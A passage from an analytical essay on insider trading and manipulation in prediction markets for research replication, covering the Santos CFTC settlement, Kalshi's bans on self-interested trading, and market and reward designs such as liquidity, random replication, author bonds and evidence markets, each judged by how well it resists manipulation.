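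Santos owed nobody a duty to keep his own travel plans secret, so he hadn't misappropriated anything. The CFTC instead alleged manipulation, because he could influence the event and had made misleading statements to move the price. He settled on 31 July, agreeing to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and accept a three-year trading ban. The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* reports that he neither admitted nor denied the findings. His lawyer told Newsday that Santos had not intended to deceive anyone. Akin Gump calls this the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market, but because Santos settled, no court has ruled on the theory.

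### Silent authors and authors who exaggerate

The same distinction can apply to an author who knows about a failed attempt, buys NO and says nothing about it. If the information is her own, her position is like Santos's before he made any public statements, and she probably hasn't committed insider trading as the CFTC defines it. That could change if she had promised her university, funder or co-authors to keep the data confidential.

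Other people in her laboratory have less freedom to trade. Akin Gump suggests that a member of Santos's staff who traded on his secret travel plans could have faced an insider trading charge. A research assistant who heard about the failed experiment in confidence would be in a similar position, as would a replicator who had promised to keep a result secret. The rules that Dreber and colleagues set in 2012 and 2014 therefore match the legal distinction fairly well, because they restricted replicators and did not mention authors.

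Now suppose the author exaggerates. She spends $53.48 on 88 YES contracts, which raises the price from 50% to 70.7%, and then posts that her experiment has worked every time. Readers believe her and push the price to 80%. She sells them all for about $63 and makes nearly $10, whatever the replication finds. This is close to what the CFTC accused Santos of doing. One difference is that the CFTC described the event as one that Santos "controlled", as lawyers at Foley & Lardner (2026) note, whereas an author rarely has that much control over an independent replication.

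An author may also publish a paper that mentions only the successful experiment, then stay silent during trading. The paper is misleading, but she may have written it long before anyone planned a market. The papers in the 2012 and 2014 markets dated from 2008, so their authors could hardly have left anything out to deceive traders. Such an omission would cost a trader as much as a lie told during trading, but would be much harder to treat as manipulation of the contract.

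Even while the law is unsettled, organisers could refuse to list a claim until its author states how many times she ran the experiment and what happened each time. If she answered truthfully, other traders could take the failed attempts into account and she would have no secret to trade on. Organisers could punish an author who lied, because she would have made a false statement to the market itself. They should ask every author, including those who don't plan to trade, because otherwise an author with something to hide could avoid the question by not trading.

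US commodities law may not cover research contracts. The Blank Rome lawyers explain that the CFTC has authority only if the event could have a financial, economic or commercial consequence. A contract on a drug trial would probably meet that test, but one on a study of ten-minute walks and anagrams might not. In that case, only the organisers' rules would protect traders.

### Kalshi's wider ban

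Exchanges can forbid trades that the law allows. Kalshi bars anyone with any influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". In a replication market, this rule would exclude the replicators, an author who had sent them the anagrams from her study, and perhaps a colleague who had answered one question about the procedure. It would also stop an author from honestly betting on her own claim, as Hanson and Crane want her to do.

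Kalshi has enforced the rule against politicians who bet on their own campaigns. In February 2026, it fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246 and suspended him for five years. Sweet (2026) reports in *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies after realizing that Congress* that Kalshi announced a specific ban on such bets in March, after two senators had proposed legislation that could have severely limited the industry.

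In April, Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for five years each. SiliconANGLE's *Kalshi suspends three congressional candidates for making bets on their own elections* (2026) names them as Mark Moran, Matt Klein and Ezekiel Enriquez. Klein and Enriquez settled and paid roughly $530 and $780. Moran's Virginia case was contested, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and Akin Gump puts the fine at $6,229. Kalshi called these bets "political insider trading", although a candidate who trades on his own plans hasn't taken information from anyone else.

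Campaign staff are harder to identify. Kalshi compares its users' names with those of staff listed in Federal Election Commission data, and says it has blocked dozens of staff since May (KDNK, 2026). At least one staffer showed NPR records of recent trades and said they had got round the system. The system catches people who trade under their own names, so we can't tell from the number blocked how many others succeeded.

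A research market could check its traders' names against each paper's author list. This would easily identify authors, but it would miss research assistants, reviewers and colleagues who had heard about a failed experiment. Polymarket has a team of 16 people and a surveillance system that produces hundreds of alerts a day, but the organisers of a replication market are unlikely to have anything comparable.

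Other traders could give some help in policing the market. According to The Block, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told a conference that trades on the exchange are visible and that 100 people complained within minutes about the betting on Santos. Mansour has an interest in presenting his exchange as easy to police. Still, everybody knows whom to suspect when a contract concerns one person or a claim with an author's name on it.

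### When the price decides who gets money

Macey and Enriques think regulators should worry less about informed traders in prediction markets than in stock markets. Share prices help direct investment in a US market worth about $60 trillion, so Macey and Enriques consider strict rules there worth the expense. Prediction markets mainly produce forecasts, and the contracts outstanding on Kalshi and Polymarket's US platforms are worth less than $500 million. A trader with better information usually improves those forecasts. Macey and Enriques would therefore leave lawfully informed traders alone but not allow contracts that reward people for changing the outcome to be listed.

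Some writers compare prediction market contracts to life insurance bought by a stranger, who would profit from the death without suffering any loss. The law refuses to recognise these policies, even when no one has been murdered. The comparison does not fit research claims well. A sceptic who bets against a study has no other stake in it, yet the market needs sceptics. The study's author does have a stake, and she is often better able than a stranger to interfere with the test of her claim.

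Macey and Enriques's argument supports letting an author trade silently on what she knows. It is less reassuring about an author who pushes the price up, because they think manipulation through trades alone usually defeats itself, but the pushes on Manifold lasted for weeks. A market on a research claim may be just as thinly traded.

One argument for regulating prediction markets lightly assumes that they don't allocate money, but a research market does if a funder awards grants based on its prices. If no grant or job depends on the price, an author has little reason to distort it, and organisers can reasonably let her trade under her own name. Excluding her is easier to defend if a funder will act on the price. The market would lose some good news, but little bad news, because an author who needed a high price would have kept that to herself anyway.

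## Market and reward designs that reduce manipulation

Rules about who may trade don't change an author's incentives, but organisers can change them too, by altering the market maker, the rewards or how they choose which claims to test. Each of these changes has a drawback, and several make another kind of manipulation more profitable.

### A more liquid market

The simplest change is to increase b. Suppose an author thinks her claim has an even chance of being true and will receive $100 times the final price. She will push the price from 50% to 70.7% if b is $100, but only to 52.5% if b is $1,000, and she will spend about the same amount in both cases ($53 and $51).

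Raising the liquidity parameter b from $100 to $1,000 increases the sponsor's maximum loss from $69 to $693 per claim, or about $30,500 for 44 claims. Honest traders also need more money to correct a price. Suppose 27 traders each divide $100 evenly among 23 claims. At b = $1,000, together they could move a price only from 50% to about 55%, so they could do little to correct a bad opening price unless the organisers also gave them larger accounts.

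A larger b also makes trivial claims more profitable. An author with a $100 account who is 95% sure of her claim expects to make $41.54 at b = $100 and $81.36 at b = $1,000. If she had enough money to move the price to 95% at b = $1,000, she would expect to make $495.

Liquidity is a reasonable defence when authors have little to gain from a high price. But if a grant makes the outside payoff $10,000 times the price, keeping the author from pushing the price above 52.5% requires a liquidity parameter b of $100,000. The sponsor could then lose $69,315 on one claim, enough to repeat the walking study many times.

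### Rewards for results instead of prices

If the funder pays the author $100 if her claim replicates, instead of $100 times the price, her trades no longer affect her reward. If she is risk-neutral, she then does best by trading until the price matches her true belief. The author who knows about a failed attempt now has a reason to sell until the price reaches 25%, instead of leaving it at 50%.

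A cautious author may still distort the price, this time downwards. Suppose she has $100 in her account, expects another $100 if the replication succeeds, and has logarithmic utility. If she thinks success and failure are equally likely, she will buy NO until the price falls to about 40%, to insure against losing the reward.

The larger problem is that the author now has a greater financial stake in the test's result. Each percentage point she adds to the chance of a successful replication is worth $1 to her. Under the price-based reward, she would have held 88 YES contracts, so a point would have been worth 88 cents. With a $10,000 reward, a point is worth $100, while the contracts that a $100 account can buy in a market that opens at 50% make it worth at most $1.49.

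Rewards for results also arrive late. A funder who has to choose between grant applications this month can't wait for next year's replications. If the funder uses market prices instead, the authors again have a payoff outside the market that depends on the price.

### Testing claims at random

Replications are expensive, so Dreber and colleagues suggest running markets on many studies and replicating a random subset after trading closes. If organisers test 5% of claims and refund all trades on the rest, an author who pushes her price to 70.7% loses 47 cents on average, instead of the $9.41 she would lose if every claim were tested. The best price for her rises to 97.6%, although with $100 in her account she could push it only to 82%.

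Organisers can restore the original incentive by multiplying every gain and loss on a tested claim by 1/r, or 20. The table shows what happens to the author who pushes her price to 70.7%.

| | Every claim tested | 5% tested, payments multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim holds | Gains $34.66 (50% chance) | Gains $693 (2.5% chance) |
| Claim fails | Loses $53.48 (50% chance) | Loses $1,070 (2.5% chance) |
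| Claim not tested | Never happens | $0 (95% chance) |
| Average result | Loses $9.41 | Loses $9.41 |
| Standard deviation | $44 | $201 |

The average is the same, but the variance is 21 times as large. A sceptic who corrects the price takes on the same extra risk for an expected gain of $9.41, and many people would turn down that trade.

The organisers may also be unable to collect $1,070 from someone with a $100 account. If they cap each trader's loss at $100, a trader can stake only $5 before multiplication, which moves the price from 50% to 52.4%. This cap restricts honest traders as much as manipulators.

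The organisers could avoid the debts by selling contracts like lottery tickets, with no refunds. Each contract pays $20 if they test the claim and it holds. The author's $53.48 buys a 2.5% chance of $1,763. She can't lose more than she paid, but her risk is even greater. The sponsor also needs enough cash for the rare large payouts.

Random testing saves money on replications but not on subsidies. With 1,000 claims, the organisers run 50 replications instead of 1,000, but they can still lose up to about $69,000 to traders. The multiplied payments also give an author more reason to manipulate the result of a tested claim. Once she learns that the organisers have drawn her claim, each point of influence over the result is worth $17.63 to her instead of 88 cents.

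Choosing at random which claims to test makes prices easier to interpret. If organisers refund trades on untested claims, the price forecasts success only among the claims they test. Srinivasan and colleagues give a similar example from health policy, in which a market might forecast more deaths with a measure than without it because governments adopt the measure when death rates are high. If organisers could test only claims whose authors sent materials, prices would forecast success only among those claims.

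### Letting prices choose the replications

Dreber and colleagues also suggest using prices to decide what to replicate, for example by testing the claims that seem least likely to hold up. This gives traders a new reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this with the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The company will invest in whichever has the higher market probability of making a profit, and will refund trades on the other.

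The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and refunds her trade on solar, so she earns nothing. If she reports her true estimate for solar but says wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to score 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can check a forecast about the option the decision-maker rejects.

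The same trick works with two research claims if the organisers replicate the one with the higher price. Suppose claim A is priced at 70% and claim B at 50%, and a trader knows that A's true chance of replicating is 30% and that B's price is right. If she only corrects A's price to 30%, the organisers test B and refund her trades on A. If she also pushes B down to 29%, they test A and refund her trades on B, so the false price costs her nothing and, with b = $100, she expects to make $34 on A.

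Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are strictly best only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen. Suppose the organisers test the higher-priced claim 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and divide all payments on the tested claim by the chance it had of being tested. The trader now expects $34 from correcting A whichever claim has the higher price, and pushing B to 29% would cost her $9.70 on average. The drawback is that the organisers must sometimes test the lower-priced claim, which they would otherwise skip.

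Holzmeister and colleagues' decision market chose two of its 26 replications at random from the 17 claims in the middle of the ranking, so each of those claims had about a 12% chance of being replicated. Organisers would have to multiply payments on those claims by 8.5 to make accuracy on them as valuable to traders as accuracy on the claims at either end.

In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), several forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. This lets a decision-maker leave some options out of the random draw and still reward honest forecasts for the rest. That would help if a few claims were too expensive or dangerous to test. The method seems unlikely to work if the forecasters share their winnings, since they would no longer be competing.

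The proof by Chen and colleagues also assumes that traders don't care which option the decision-maker picks, but an author usually cares whether anyone tests her claim. If organisers replicate the claims with the lowest prices, she can push up the price of hers to avoid the test, even if no funder looks at that price. Chen and colleagues describe a scheme by Craig Boutilier that compensates an expert when the decision-maker chooses an option she dislikes. Using it here would mean paying authors for the harm a replication might do them, and somebody would have to estimate that harm.

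### A bond from the author

Organisers could require an author to deposit a bond when she lists a claim and keep it if the claim fails. If listing is worth V to her, the bond is B, and the claim has a chance q of holding, she expects to gain V − (1 − q)B. Listing is worthwhile if

q ≥ 1 − V/B

If listing is worth $100 and the bond is $500, an author has to be at least 80% confident in her claim for listing it to be worthwhile. The bond works well against planted claims. An author who gives her claim a 5% chance expects to forfeit $475, far more than the $49 she could make by betting against it from a 50% opening. But the bond does little to stop trivial claims, since an author who is 95% sure expects to forfeit only $25. It mainly discourages claims with uncertain outcomes, for which a forecast would be most useful.

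A compulsory bet in favour of the claim puts the same money at risk as a bond, but also pays a profit if the claim holds. If the author had to spend $500 on YES at b = $100, she would list her claim if she were at least 70% confident. The purchase would also drive the price to 99.7%, so readers would learn nothing about the claim from it. A bond doesn't affect the price, but it also doesn't stop the author from pushing the price herself, because the amount she forfeits doesn't depend on the price. With k = $100, the price that benefits her most is still 70.7%.

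The bond also gives her a reason to interfere with the replication, since each percentage point added to its chance of success saves her $5 on average. If the organisers test only 5% of claims and return the bond on the others, the bond has to be $10,000 to keep the threshold at 80%. Few researchers could afford that, and those with true claims would sometimes lose it when a replication failed by chance.

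### Averaging prices and discounting late trades

A funder who looks only at the closing price gives authors a reason to push the price in the last minutes of trading. The funder could instead use the average price over two weeks. An hour at 70.7% adds 0.06 percentage points to a two-week average that would otherwise be 50%, so an author has to push early, when other traders have time to respond.

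Averaging therefore depends on other traders correcting the price. On Manifold, about three quarters of a small push to the price remained after a week, so most of it would have counted towards a weekly average. Averaging also weakens the effect of real news. If somebody discovers a serious flaw on the last day and the price falls from 50% to 25%, the two-week average is still 48%.

The best evidence for averaging comes from Polymarket, where most signs of manipulation disappeared after it switched to settling contracts on an average Bitcoin price. This supports averaging the price of the contract itself only indirectly, because the traders were moving the price of Bitcoin to win a contract.

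Discounting addresses a different problem, which is traders who bluff or withhold information to make more money later. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proposed a version that makes bluffing less profitable but doesn't eliminate it. They apply the same discount to a trader's forecast and to the forecast it replaces. Ban discounts each forecast according to when the trader made it. He proves that under mild conditions, a steep enough discount makes immediate honesty the best strategy, unless the traders' signals are perfectly correlated. (His example of the expert who stays silent until Tuesday is one of the exceptions.)

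Logarithmic scores are never positive, so Ban's discount multiplies them by a factor that grows with time. Suppose the factor is 1 at the start of trading and 1.2 at the end. With b = $100, a trader who restates a price of 50% at the end loses $13.86 whatever the outcome, because her forecast carries a larger penalty than the one it replaces. This would stop the author from pushing a 50% price just before the close, since the most she could gain by doing so without the discount is $11.30.

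A discount meant to bring information out early can also protect an author who manipulates the market, because it can keep a false price in place. If an author had pushed the price to 70.7% on the first day, a sceptic who restored it to 50% at the end would lose $4.45 on average with the discount, instead of gaining $9.41 without it.

### Paying for evidence

Prices don't show why traders believe what they do, and an author can trade on a failed experiment without mentioning it. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market that pays for evidence as well as forecasts, and name the replicability of a finding as one possible use. Their market maker is an LMSR whose liquidity parameter falls as traders submit better evidence. A trader receives

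b_new ln(p_new) − b_old ln(p_old)

where p is the probability that the old or new forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering b raises the trader's payment.

Suppose the author submits her notes on the failed attempt, which lowers b from $100 to $90. If she leaves the price at 50%, she earns $6.93 whatever the replication finds. If she also moves the price to 25%, she expects to earn $18.70, compared with $13.08 for the same trade without submitting the notes. The sponsor's maximum loss stays at $69 because it depends only on the starting value of b.

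Hossain and colleagues prove that when a replication settles the market, a trader does best by stating her true belief and submitting all her evidence. This result assumes that she cares only about what the market pays her. An author who also receives $100 times the price would lose $25 if her evidence lowered it from 50% to 25%. She would withhold the evidence unless submitting it also lowered b, the market's liquidity parameter, to about $79 or less. Lower liquidity would then make it cheaper for her to push the price back up. At b = $50, an author who believes her claim has an even chance of replicating would push the price to 81%.

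The market can also settle without a replication. After traders have submitted K pieces of evidence, a random draw decides the outcome, with better odds for the side that has more support. The evidence affects those odds more when a setting called the temperature, τ, is lower. By withholding evidence, a trader who holds m pieces can change the probabilities of YES and NO by at most m/(τK) combined, or half that for YES alone. With K = 100, m = 10 and τ = 1, she can change the chance of YES by at most five points. But at that temperature, YES would win only 73% of the time even if all 100 pieces supported it. Lowering τ to 0.1 would make YES almost certain to win in that case, but it would also raise the limit on her influence to 50 points. If five such traders withheld evidence together at τ = 1, their combined limit would be 25 points.

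These limits address withholding evidence but not fabricating it, so someone has to check the evidence. Hossain and colleagues reject other traders as checkers because those who hold contracts would approve only evidence that favours their side. Those who plan to trade later would approve none, because approving evidence would reduce the liquidity they hope to profit from.

One proposal is to use a language model as the judge. If evidence settles the market, a trader can challenge a ruling by staking money, which she loses if the judge doesn't change the ruling. If a replication settles the market, the judge gives a forecast before and after each submission, and the size of the change determines how much credit the evidence gets. An author could exploit this by splitting her evidence. Suppose one experiment moves the judge's forecast from 50% to 70% and another moves it back to 50%. The two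 would earn no credit if she submitted them together, but each would earn some if she submitted them separately.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a single point of failure. They also assume that evidence is free, although experiments cost money. They support the design with proofs but have not tested it with real traders.

### Payments that never reward sabotage

Some designs try to make interference with the outcome unprofitable. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) considers markets that might encourage harm, such as a company market on a product launch, where employees could profit by sabotaging the launch. It describes every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts without ever rewarding an action that hurts the organiser.

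The same idea works for a replication. A trader who moves the price from 50% to 25% at b = $100 holds 110 NO contracts, so she would gain $110 by sabotaging a replication that would otherwise succeed. If the organisers promise to pay her $110 if the replication succeeds, she no longer gains from sabotage. The promise doesn't change her best trade, as long as the amount doesn't depend on how she trades.

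The cost of the bonuses grows with the number of traders. An ordinary LMSR market costs the sponsor at most $69 however many people take part, because each trader in effect pays off the one before. But the sponsor has to fund each trader's bonus separately, so if 27 traders might each hold 110 NO contracts, it has to promise almost $3,000. Shi and colleagues prove that any mechanism that never rewards harmful actions costs, in the worst case, a multiple of the ordinary amount that grows in proportion to the number of traders. A bonus for every account would also encourage people to open more accounts.

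Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply a related idea to deadlines. A worker and a manager forecast when a task will be finished, and the worker controls how fast it goes. Organisers could pay a replication team the same way. In an invented example with a limit of ten weeks, a team that forecasts f weeks and takes t weeks receives, in dollars,

200 − 20t + 2tf − f²

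If the work needs six weeks, the team earns $116 by forecasting six and finishing on time, but only $104 by forecasting eight and slowing down to match. Bacon and colleagues work out which rules of this kind produce honest forecasts and full effort and leave the worker and the manager nothing to gain by colluding.

Both designs need an outcome that the organisers prefer, such as a successful launch or an early finish, but in a replication the organisers want an accurate result, whichever way it goes. The $110 bonus removes the reward for sabotage but increases the reward for making a false claim pass. A payment that rewarded neither would have to be the same whether the claim held or failed, so it would give nobody a reason to forecast accurately. Replications therefore still need independent replicators and a fixed protocol.

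### The designs compared

In the table, "less" means a design reduces a kind of manipulation, and "more" means it increases it. "Proved" means the effect follows mathematically for risk-neutral traders, "tested" means there is data from real traders, and "argued" means there is neither proof nor data. A dash means no clear effect. Random replication is compared with testing the same share of claims without multiplying payments.

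| Design | Pushing the price | Fake volume | Several accounts | Collusion rings | Choice of listings | Influence on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger b | Less, proved | – | Less, proved | Less, proved | More, proved | More, proved |
| Rewards for results | Less, proved | Less, argued | Less, argued | Less, argued | More, argued | More, proved |
| Random replication, payments multiplied | Less, proved | – | – | Less, proved | Less, argued | More, proved |
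| Selection by price, with a chance for every claim | Less, proved if traders don't care which claim is tested | – | – | – | – | – |
| Author's bond | – | – | – | – | Fewer planted claims but more trivial ones, argued | Less sabotage but more false help, argued |
| Average price | Less if others correct it, argued | – | – | – | – | Less if a price settles the contract, tested on Bitcoin contracts |
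| Discount on late trades | Less bluffing, proved | – | – | – | – | – |
| Evidence market | Mixed, argued | – | – | More if evidence settles it, argued | – | Limit on withholding, proved |
| Payments that never reward sabotage | – | – | More, argued | – | – | Less sabotage, proved, but more false help |
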